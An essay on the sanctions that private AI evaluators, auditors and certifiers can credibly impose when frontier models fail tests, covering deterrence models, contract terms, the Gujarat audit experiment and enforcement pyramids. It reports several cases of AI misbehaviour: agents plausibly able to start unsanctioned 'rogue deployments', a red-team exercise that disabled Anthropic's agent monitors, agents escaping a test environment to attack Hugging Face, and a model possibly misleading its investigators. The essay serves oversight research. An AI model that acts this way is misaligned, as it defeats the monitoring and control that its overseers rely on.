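# What sanctions private AI overseers can credibly impose when a model fails evaluation

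## Private AI overseers, failed evaluations and what makes a sanction credible

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. They test these models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, mostly in-house. Over the past few years, a small field of outside organisations has emerged to check that work. Some run their own tests, others review the companies' safety claims, and others sell audits and certificates. Private overseers are the non-governmental organisations that evaluate, audit or certify AI models or their developers.

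An overseer makes an adverse finding when it concludes that a model, safeguard or safety argument falls short of the standard. A public regulator with the legal authority could then fine the developer or forbid the release. A private overseer usually can't do either, but it can publish its findings, withdraw a certificate, or refer the matter to someone with more power. These measures may or may not matter to the developer.

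### Who the overseers are

The best-known non-profit evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free "tokens", or free use of the companies' models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, put the cost of one METR inquiry, into a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, at $400,000 in tokens. OpenAI paid for the credits.

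Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend), used to be a non-profit project too. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It has raised money from investors and is building tools to monitor AI coding agents, while still evaluating frontier models. Its first intended customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, so it may sell to firms it also evaluates. To protect its mission, it has reserved board seats for directors independent of both the company and its funders.

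Commercial auditors and certifiers come from an older trade. Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman, an accredited certification body, had certified its system for managing AI under the international standard ISO 42001. A startup named the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company created AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) obtained an AIUC-1 certificate in August 2026 for an agent that interviews its staff, after more than 900 technical tests.

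The newest kind of private overseer, the independent verification organization (IVO), so far exists only in law. An IVO is a private AI auditor that a state agency has designated as competent. California created the category in September 2026 with SB 813, which gives the agency until January 2028 to write the designation rules and does not require any developer to hire an IVO (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

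Government testers do much the same work as private overseers, but they are part of the state. The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Even so, neither has much power of its own. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill. CAISI also works by agreement, most recently with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory access to models, and of a power to stop them, among the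 gaps. Still, government testers' findings start out inside the government, whereas a private overseer has to get its findings there.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An audit checks a developer's claims, practices or legal compliance against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It says a serious audit needs deep access to non-public information and should cover the whole company, because a model can do harm without reaching the public. It also says that such audits did not yet exist in December 2025, and that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

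Certification goes a step further. The certifier attests that the holder meets a standard, usually for a limited time, and outsiders can rely on the certificate without reading the audit, though they need to check what it covers. Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate covers the company's policies, testing routines and division of responsibilities rather than any particular model, so it could remain accurate even if a new Claude model did badly on a biological weapons test. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that KPMG's own certification was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risk.

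A model can fail an evaluation only if someone has set a threshold for failure. For frontier models, the developers have mostly set these thresholds themselves, in published safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual procedure. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some thresholds are easier than others for outsiders to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, which suggests that its raters did not think they already were.

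### Four things people call failing

METR reported a dangerous capability in its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. Such a finding does not necessarily mean that anyone has broken a rule. The sensible response is to contain the model and add protection, as the developers' own frameworks provide. If an overseer punished a company for the discovery itself, the company would have a reason to look less hard next time.

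**A broken safeguard** is a protection that the developer relies on but that does not hold. A METR researcher, standing in for a misbehaving model, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR judged that the models of the time would find this very hard, because monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost at once. A broken safeguard calls for repair, a deadline and a retest. It also calls for some discretion, since a full public description of an unrepaired flaw is useful to attackers.

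**A safety argument is unsupported** when a reviewer finds that the developer's evidence does not justify its conclusion, though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. METR considers this kind of question in its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The Frontier Model Forum lists some common faults: treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, selecting favourable data and dismissing the rest, circular reasoning, and underestimating attackers' abilities. The developer can respond with better evidence or a weaker claim. Until it does, the overseer should withhold its endorsement. Whether the release should also wait depends on who has the burden of proof, and the developer and overseer can easily disagree about that if they have not settled it beforehand.

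A developer may break a rule by skipping a test that its safety framework promised, or by misleading the people examining it. The fault then lies in the company's conduct, so retesting the model would not fix it, and the model itself may be harmless. California requires large frontier developers to write, publish and implement a safety framework, so a broken promise there may also break the law. Ordinary penalties are most appropriate in these cases, and public authorities have the clearest interest in them. The severity of the penalty should depend on intent. Financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud, as Brundage and colleagues note, and AI overseers likewise need to distinguish between forgetting to run a test and concealing one.

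A single episode can involve all of these. Suppose a developer learns that its model can plan cyberattacks, releases it behind a filter that testers can bypass, writes that the filter is adequate, and omits the failed test from its report. If an overseer announced only that "the model failed", no one would know which of these it meant or what the developer therefore had to fix.

### Three tests of a credible sanction

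A sanction is credible if the overseer is able and willing to impose it, and if it would leave the developer worse off than complying would.

An overseer must first have the right to impose a sanction. An evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement may be barred from releasing a damning result. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders seldom see, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work. Certifiers have more control over their own certificates, provided the contract lets them withdraw one before it expires.

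A sanction's credibility also depends on whether the overseer is willing to impose it. Game theorists call a threat non-credible if the person making it would be better off not following through when the time came, and this is a serious problem for private overseers. An evaluator that publishes a harsh finding may lose access to the next model. A certifier that withdraws a certificate loses a client, and its other clients may look for a more lenient firm. Brundage and colleagues attribute part of the failure of financial auditors at Enron and Wirecard to the auditors' dependence on a few large clients for most of their revenue. METR removes one such pressure by refusing company money, but it still needs access and tokens. None of this shows that METR or Apollo Research has ever softened a finding. Still, a developer deciding whether to cut corners will guess how the overseer will respond,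 and it is more likely to expect leniency if the overseer has something to lose.

Last, the penalty must harm the developer more than compliance would. Losing a certificate that no customer asks for does almost no harm, however firmly the certifier acts. Compliance can be very damaging in this industry, since a few weeks' delay may let a rival release first.

### The deterrence condition

These tests fit into a short inequality, a bare version of the economic model of crime that Gary Becker set out in 1968. A developer that cares only about its expected costs will comply when

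p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the overseer detects the failure, q is the chance that the sanction follows once it has, L is the developer's loss if the sanction lands, and C is the cost of complying. The right and the will to act both enter through q.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is about to release a model whose safeguards are not ready. Finishing them would take a month and cost $40 million in work and lost sales (C). The developer puts the chance of detection at 0.5 (p). It thinks the chance that the overseer would then publish is 0.4 (q), because the overseer would like to be invited back. Publication would cost the developer $150 million in lost contracts (L). The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × $150 million = $30 million, which is less than the $40 million cost of finishing the safeguards, so the developer releases the model without finishing them.

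One way to get the developer to finish the safeguards is to raise L, but with p and q unchanged, L would have to exceed $40 million ÷ 0.2 = $200 million, five times the cost of complying. Another is to raise q. Suppose the contract obliges the overseer to publish every adverse finding on a fixed date, and the developer now puts q at 0.8. The expected penalty rises to $60 million, so finishing the safeguards becomes cheaper, even though the loss from publication is still $150 million. This helps an overseer with no power to impose fines, because it can often do more about q than about L.

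Detection may be the harder part. Brundage and colleagues describe current assessments as one-off snapshots, and companies often update their systems without giving assessors access again. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. For a failure of that kind, the probability of detection, p, is close to zero, so even a very large penalty would have little deterrent effect.

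The inequality also ignores overseers' mistakes. If a developer that complies still runs a chance f of an undeserved sanction, compliance reduces its expected loss by less, and the condition becomes (p × q − f) × L > C. In the improved version of the example, an f of 0.05 lowers the left side from $60 million to $52.5 million, which is still enough. At f = 0.15 it is $37.5 million, and the developer is better off shipping. Careless accusations therefore weaken deterrence as well as being unfair. Real developers also won't always follow this calculation. Some will finish the safeguards because their staff insist, and others will misjudge p and q badly.

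### Direct and indirect sanctions

An overseer can impose a direct sanction alone, while an indirect sanction takes effect only if somebody else acts on the finding. Brundage and colleagues have high hopes for indirect sanctions, suggesting that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models and that governments could write audit requirements into their purchasing. In both cases q depends on an outsider's decision as well as the overseer's. Even a direct sanction such as publication gets most of its force from how customers, investors and staff react, but it still counts as direct because the overseer can impose it alone.

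| Sanction | Direct or indirect | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an adverse finding | Direct | The overseer, if its contract allows |
| Refusing to endorse a safety argument | Direct | The overseer |
| Suspending or withdrawing a certificate | Direct | The certifier |
| Ending the engagement | Direct | The overseer |
| Holding back a release | Indirect | The developer, or an authority that can compel it |
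| Worse insurance terms or no cover | Indirect | Insurers |
| Loss of contracts | Indirect | Customers, including governments |
| Referral for legal enforcement | Indirect | A regulator, prosecutor or other public authority |

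## Agreeing the overseer's rights before testing begins

An overseer's right to publish an adverse finding, or even mention it to a regulator, usually depends on a contract it signed before it saw the model. The overseer has leverage before signing because the developer wants an outside name in its launch documents and the overseer can refuse to lend its own. Once a test has gone badly, the developer has strong reason to enforce the contract as written rather than give the overseer more rights.

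OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes clauses from the company's agreements with outside testers. Testers must submit any publication to OpenAI and obtain its written approval. Confidential information covers the outputs of unreleased models, anything testers produce using those models, and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR and Apollo Research, but the approval clause does not limit it to those grounds. Under these terms, an evaluator that found a serious flaw in an unreleased model could tell only OpenAI, unless a law or court compelled disclosure. In the deterrence condition, q (the chance that a sanction follows detection) would be largely up to OpenAI.

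### Access and time

A weak access clause lets the evaluator query a nearly finished model only through the interface customers use, with the safety filters on, and read only the documents the developer selects. A strong clause lets the evaluator test several versions of the model, including one without safeguards, read the model's raw reasoning, examine logs and incident records, interview staff, and widen the inquiry when something unexpected turns up. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen an inquiry because a company can meet every requirement of a narrow audit and leave the worst risk unexamined. A strong clause should also require the developer to keep a working copy of the tested model, because nobody can repeat a disputed test without one.

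Under a weak time clause, the launch date determines when testing ends, so any delay in setting up access leaves the evaluator less time. A strong clause starts the testing period when the access works and gives the evaluator an extension if the developer changes the model or hands over evidence late. The clause should also cover computing allowances, because an evaluator with a million pages of records and a low limit on how fast it can process them is short of time even if the testing period is long.

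The conclusions a finding can support depend on how much access and time the overseer has. Brundage and colleagues describe this relationship in their four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with very rough costs.

| Level | Access and time | What an auditor could conclude | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system and some internal information, for weeks or a few months | Testing found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
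| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, full safety arguments and staff interviews, for months | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules this time | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models, records and decisions, over several years | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly several million dollars a year |
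| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks down to the hardware by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that the designers did not foresee | Possibly several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

Even with shallow access, a tester who gets past a safeguard in three weeks has shown that it can fail, while an unsuccessful attempt shows much less. An AAL-1 engagement can therefore justify an adverse finding about a broken safeguard, but not a certificate for the whole company. It is also of little use for proving deceit, because auditors at that level take the company's statements largely at face value. Poor access can also raise f, the chance of an undeserved sanction, for example if the evaluator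 never sees a protection that the finished product will have.

### Who pays

The weakest payment clause makes part of the fee depend on the result, or on the developer's "acceptance" of the report, which can have the same effect. OpenAI says it never does this. It offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or free use of its models, and some decline it.

A fixed fee removes only part of the pressure, since the evaluator may still hope for the next contract. Financial auditing partly addresses this by treating a client as a threat to independence once it supplies about 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that specialist AI auditors could stay under such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers to work for. A strong clause therefore removes all of the developer's control over payment. Brundage and colleagues would require this at AAL-3,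 and they wanted to see progress towards such payment models by the end of 2026.

### Redaction, publication and who else may know

A weak redaction clause lets the developer remove anything it calls confidential without readers knowing. A stronger clause lists the permitted grounds, such as trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, sends disputes to an arbitrator, and lets the evaluator state publicly that something important is missing. An honest developer loses little by granting the right to make that statement, which makes a damaging redaction much less attractive.

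If the evaluator needs written consent to publish, the developer can block a report simply by not answering. Stronger terms give the developer a fixed period to review the draft and correct factual errors. The evaluator then publishes the report, including the developer's objections, on a date set in the contract. The date matters because a warning is most useful before the model is released. One of OpenAI's published clauses lifts confidentiality from non-commercial research on publicly available versions of its technology. An evaluator relying on that exemption can speak only once the model is out, which is too late to affect the decision to release it.

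The contract should also name the people with whom the evaluator may share its findings in private. Brundage and colleagues would send the full, unredacted report to the company's board and relevant executives and, in some cases, to regulators. This protects against a safety team that buries bad news, and it lets the evaluator warn someone about a flaw too dangerous to publish. A weak clause lets the evaluator disclose only what the law requires. OpenAI's published wording has such an exception, and it also obliges the recipient of the confidential information to try to limit the disclosure. On its face, the exception would not cover a voluntary warning to a public authority.

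### When the developer ends the engagement

If the developer can end the work at any time and the evaluator must then keep quiet, the developer can wait for the preliminary results and leave if they are bad. This weakens every other right the evaluator has under the contract. A strong exit clause lets the evaluator announce that the work began, when it ended and who ended it, and preserves the evaluator's right to publish what it had already found.

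Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, AI auditors should draw an adverse inference, as existing financial auditing standards allow. This means counting the refusal against the company instead of treating the missing evidence as neutral. The rule is useful when a company withdraws only partially, but it only works if the auditor can say publicly that it asked for access and the company refused.

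### What METR agreed to in 2026

METR worked under two quite different sets of terms in 2026. The more generous set governed its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined internal models at four companies over a four-week window. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public facts about it could be published. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. It sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. These terms gave METR more editorial control than some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

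METR listed the weaknesses in the terms. A company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company started and dropped out. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a business choosing between suppliers would want them.

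The other engagement followed an emergency. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that AI agents OpenAI was testing in July had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could describe the arrangement in unusual detail because OpenAI had agreed at the outset to let the investigators publish the main terms. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. The original plan allowed two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. The investigators took no payment apart from roughly $400,000 in computing credits. On the later visits, OpenAI raised their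 processing limit from 40 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) per minute to 180 million, and then to 400 million.

The scope was narrow. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators could not ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. They received about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

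OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty passages, down from more than a hundred in the private report, and removed some context about how the main model was trained. METR said that none of the redacted material was important to its conclusions, except where it had noted otherwise.

Critics objected that the team was far too small and that OpenAI had excluded the most important questions. Some argued that no other industry would call an inquiry independent if its subject could redact the report and decline to invite the investigators next time. They also disliked the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse most of the evidence. METR itself listed this as a limitation and could not rule out that the model had misled it. More sympathetic readers replied that OpenAI had let the team return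 when its data was insufficient, and that a limited outside account was better than only the company's own.

The complaint about scope is hard to answer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR itself thinks outsiders need to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The complaint about editing is only partly right. OpenAI had no stated power to rewrite METR's conclusions, and METR could tell readers if an important redaction remained in dispute. But nearly all the evidence was non-public, so the right to redact non-public information covered most of it. METR also wrote that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment during drafting and redaction, though it stood by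 its conclusions.

The investigation was worth having as a source of public knowledge, but it was poorly suited to supporting a sanction because none of its seven questions was about whether OpenAI had met a standard. The findings could reflect badly on the agents without showing that the company had failed a test.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on auditors' contracts comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to file yearly environmental audits. Each plant in the study chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

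*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. The study randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around two large cities to new rules for two years. The other 240 kept the old system.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant a random auditor that it had to use. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, about $900 at the time, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest margin. Engineers from independent colleges then back-checked the audits by visiting unannounced and repeating a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter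 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper one would usually cost, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

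The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the comparison group. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

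The reforms came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues suspect the reforms depended on one another. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements, and back-checks are weak if plants can still choose auditors with a reputation for leniency. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, but all of those plants got it at the same time, so the jump may have had another cause.

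### What carries over to a small field

Back-checks look like the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a random selection of the first one's tests, provided the developer had kept the same version of the model. The difficulty is that there are few AI audits. If each audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents results in ten audits has an 89% chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but one who does so in two audits has only a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²). An AI scheme would therefore need to check most audits, or sample individual tests within every one.

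Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder to copy. The auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap between their readings usually meant something was wrong. But two honest AI evaluators can get very different results because one is better at drawing out what a model can do. Paying them to agree would penalise the evaluator who found a danger the other had missed.

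Random assignment needs a pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for scheming or for help with biological weapons. Some of them also have commercial ties to developers, such as selling them monitoring software, and would have to be excluded from those developers' audits. Even a rota of two or three evaluators would preserve the most valuable feature of the Gujarat scheme, which is that the company cannot refuse the auditor it is assigned. Brundage and colleagues suggest widening the pool by letting a lead auditor, perhaps a large accounting firm, subcontract the specialist tests.

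A central fund is feasible. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the initial money, but it is the developers' industry body, so someone else would have to decide which evaluators the fund paid. Evaluators would still depend on the companies for access, so the closest AI counterpart to the Gujarat reform would be access that the developer could not take away.

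Honest reporting did not clean up the plants by itself. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. In the deterrence condition, better contracts raised p and q, but a public authority supplied L.

### Losing access and choosing a milder evaluator

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can stop inviting that evaluator, or hire a more lenient one next time, without accusing it of anything. Outsiders may never notice, because some developers do not disclose who tested their models. The plants in Gujarat shopped for auditors in the same way, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win business.

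Developers gain less by switching evaluators if evaluators insist on the same minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum has begun to recommend such terms in a standard called AEF-1, which covers conflicts of interest, bars payment that depends on results and protects evaluators' freedom to choose their methods. This works only while competent evaluators keep to the terms, and a newcomer that needs clients may not. Brundage and colleagues propose a public register that shows each company's lead auditor and that auditor's latest conclusions. If it also recorded engagements that ended early, a developer would find it harder to replace a strict evaluator quietly.

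The parties can also preregister the evaluation, as scientists do with studies, by writing down the tests, measures and pass marks before any results exist. The developer then can't argue for an easier standard after a bad result, and the evaluator can't easily be accused of inventing a harsher one. If the evaluator is replaced, the new criteria can be compared with the published ones, so a sudden softening would be visible.

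Anyone with an account can do some research on a released model without a contract, but the developer can close that account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of seven leading developers had policies that comprehensively protected outside researchers. Their terms of service often prohibited tests that safety research requires, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and researchers who reported flaws risked suspension or legal action. More than a year earlier, many AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

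The Stanford researchers propose a safe harbour, a commitment not to punish people who test a system in good faith. Company policies and safeguards from the US Department of Justice already offer something similar to researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software. Brundage and colleagues also support legal protection for auditors, but only for those who follow established good practice, so that the protection does not excuse carelessness.

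A safe harbour would leave an evaluator with less to lose in a dispute with a developer. An organisation that lost its early access could still test the public model and publish what it found, and so could researchers who never had a contract. The safe harbour would not give anyone access to unreleased models, internal safety records or systems that a company uses only in-house.

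## Matching the response to the failure: the enforcement pyramid

An overseer that has the right to publish its findings, withdraw its certificate and warn a regulator still has to decide which of these to use, and when. Developers will stop telling it about their problems if it responds to every failure with its harshest measure. But if it only ever raises failures in private, a developer can prolong the discussions until the model has been released.

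Scholars of business regulation have worked on this choice since the 1980s. Their most influential answer is responsive regulation, in which the regulator starts with persuasion, gets tougher if the company does not cooperate, and eases off when it does. They mostly had in mind public inspectors, who could turn to the law if persuasion failed. A private overseer lacks that legal power and has to work out how much of the theory still applies.

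### Tit for tat

Inspectors often go easy on firms that seem well-intentioned, and many of those firms comply even though they could exploit the leniency. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) tried to explain this without assuming that firms have a conscience. He treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did.

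Scholz based his example on two pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency worked out production changes that cut emissions further, and more cheaply, than the scrubber (a device that cleans exhaust gases) that the rules required. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years and then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed. Scholz gave rough annual figures for these two outcomes and made up figures for the other two.

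| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies in good faith** | Firm pays $2 million, emissions fall by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million, emissions fall by 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1 million, emissions fall by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million, emissions fall by 75 tons |

If the two sides meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other side does. They therefore end up in the bottom right corner, where the firm pays $3 million and the agency removes 75 tons. If both had acted in good faith, the firm would have paid $2 million and the agency would have removed 100 tons.

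Repeated meetings can change this if the agency plays tit for tat. It starts out flexible, and in each later round it copies what the firm did in the round before, so evasion brings strict enforcement and compliance brings flexibility. Whether this works depends on how much the firm cares about the next round. Scholz called this weight w. It combines the chance that there will be a next round with the lower value of money that comes later. For a typical company that was almost certain to meet the agency again, he put w at about 0.8. The firm's total costs, discounted to the present, are then:

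- always comply: 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $10 million
- always evade: 1 + (0.8 × 3) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $13 million
- evade and comply by turns: (1 + 0.8 × 4) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = $11.7 million

Complying is cheapest. At w = 0.3, the same calculations give about $2.9 million, $2.3 million and $2.4 million, so the firm does best by always evading. With these payoffs, the firm does better to comply when w is above 0.5 and to evade when it is below. A firm that believes it is in the last round has a w of zero and will evade.

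Relaxing enforcement when a firm returns to compliance matters as much as punishing evasion. Suppose the firm has evaded once and now faces strict enforcement. If it goes back to complying, it pays $4 million in the next round and $2 million in each round after that, or $12 million in all at w = 0.8. Continuing to evade would cost it $15 million. But if the agency never relaxed enforcement, compliance would cost $4 million every round, or $20 million in all, and the firm would be better off evading. Likewise, an AI overseer that never relaxes enforcement gives a developer with a bad record no reason to improve.

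For an AI developer, each round is roughly a model release. Releases may be only months apart, so w depends mainly on the chance of facing the same overseer again. If the developer thinks that chance is 40%, w is at most 0.4, and with Scholz's payoffs the developer would evade. The freedom to replace a strict evaluator therefore weakens tit for tat. The proposed public register of auditors' conclusions would help if the next evaluator read it and acted on it.

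The agency can cheat too. In Scholz's example, it might accept the firm's new production method and then demand the scrubber as well. He reports that the cooperating firm in California sent formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone, because neither side was sure it could trust the other. An AI overseer would be cheating in a similar way if a developer told it about a flaw in confidence and it promptly published the flaw as a scandal. The contract should specify how the overseer will treat problems that the developer volunteers.

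### Why one drastic sanction is not enough

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite also arrived at tit for tat, but he started from the mixed motives of managers. His *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990) argued that managers want profits, but most of them obey the law most of the time simply because it is the law. An inspector who only persuades will be exploited when managers are acting for profit, and one who starts by punishing will antagonise those who meant to comply. Punishment also takes up an inspectorate's resources. Braithwaite wrote that a very punitive mining inspectorate would spend more time in court than in mines. He added that regulators must rely more on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in frontier AI.

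Braithwaite was encouraged that a theory about self-interest and a theory about conscience led to the same advice. Their agreement makes the advice less dependent on any one view of human nature, but it isn't evidence that the advice works.

He also thought regulators needed more than two possible responses. His enforcement pyramid ranks responses by severity, and a regulator moves up only as cooperation fails. In his example, the wide base is persuasion, which regulators use most. Above it come a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres made the idea famous in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*.

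The middle steps matter because a regulator with only one drastic power can seldom use it. Braithwaite's example is an agency whose only real option is to take a television station off the air. Politicians and the public would accept this only for the most extraordinary offences, so the station can safely ignore the agency's complaints about anything less.

In the earlier deterrence example, the developer would have to spend $40 million to finish its safeguards and puts the chance of detection at 0.5. If its overseer's only sanction would cost the developer $2 billion, but the developer sees just a 1% chance that the overseer would dare to use it, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.01 × $2 billion = $10 million, which is less than the cost of finishing the safeguards. Near-certain publication would cost the developer only $150 million, but its expected penalty was $60 million.

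A certifier that can only withdraw its certificate has the same difficulty, so it could decertify few holders even when many fall short. It would need a milder sanction for a developer that files a report late and a very different one for a developer that hides a failed test.

### The benign big gun

Braithwaite went on to make a stronger claim, that regulators can rely most on persuasion when they hold the most severe sanctions. He and Peter Grabosky had sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced their rules. One cluster had enormous powers. The Reserve Bank could take over banks and seize gold, the Broadcasting Tribunal could shut down a station, and the oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig at huge cost. The core agencies in this cluster rarely or never used these powers, and they rarely prosecuted anyone. A lawyer for a consumer group called the Tribunal's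 approach "regulation by raised eyebrows". Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns". He suggested that a taller pyramid, with harsher sanctions at the top, lets regulators resolve more cases at its base, because companies would rather settle early than find out how far the agency will go.

He cautioned that the data showed only that agencies with large powers tend to regulate gently, not how effective the 96 agencies were. An agency might also leave its powers unused because it has grown too close to the industry. Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies in a single industry and when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms. Those conditions, which are much like the ones in frontier AI evaluation, help regulators and companies trust each other, but they also make it easier for the industry to capture the regulator.

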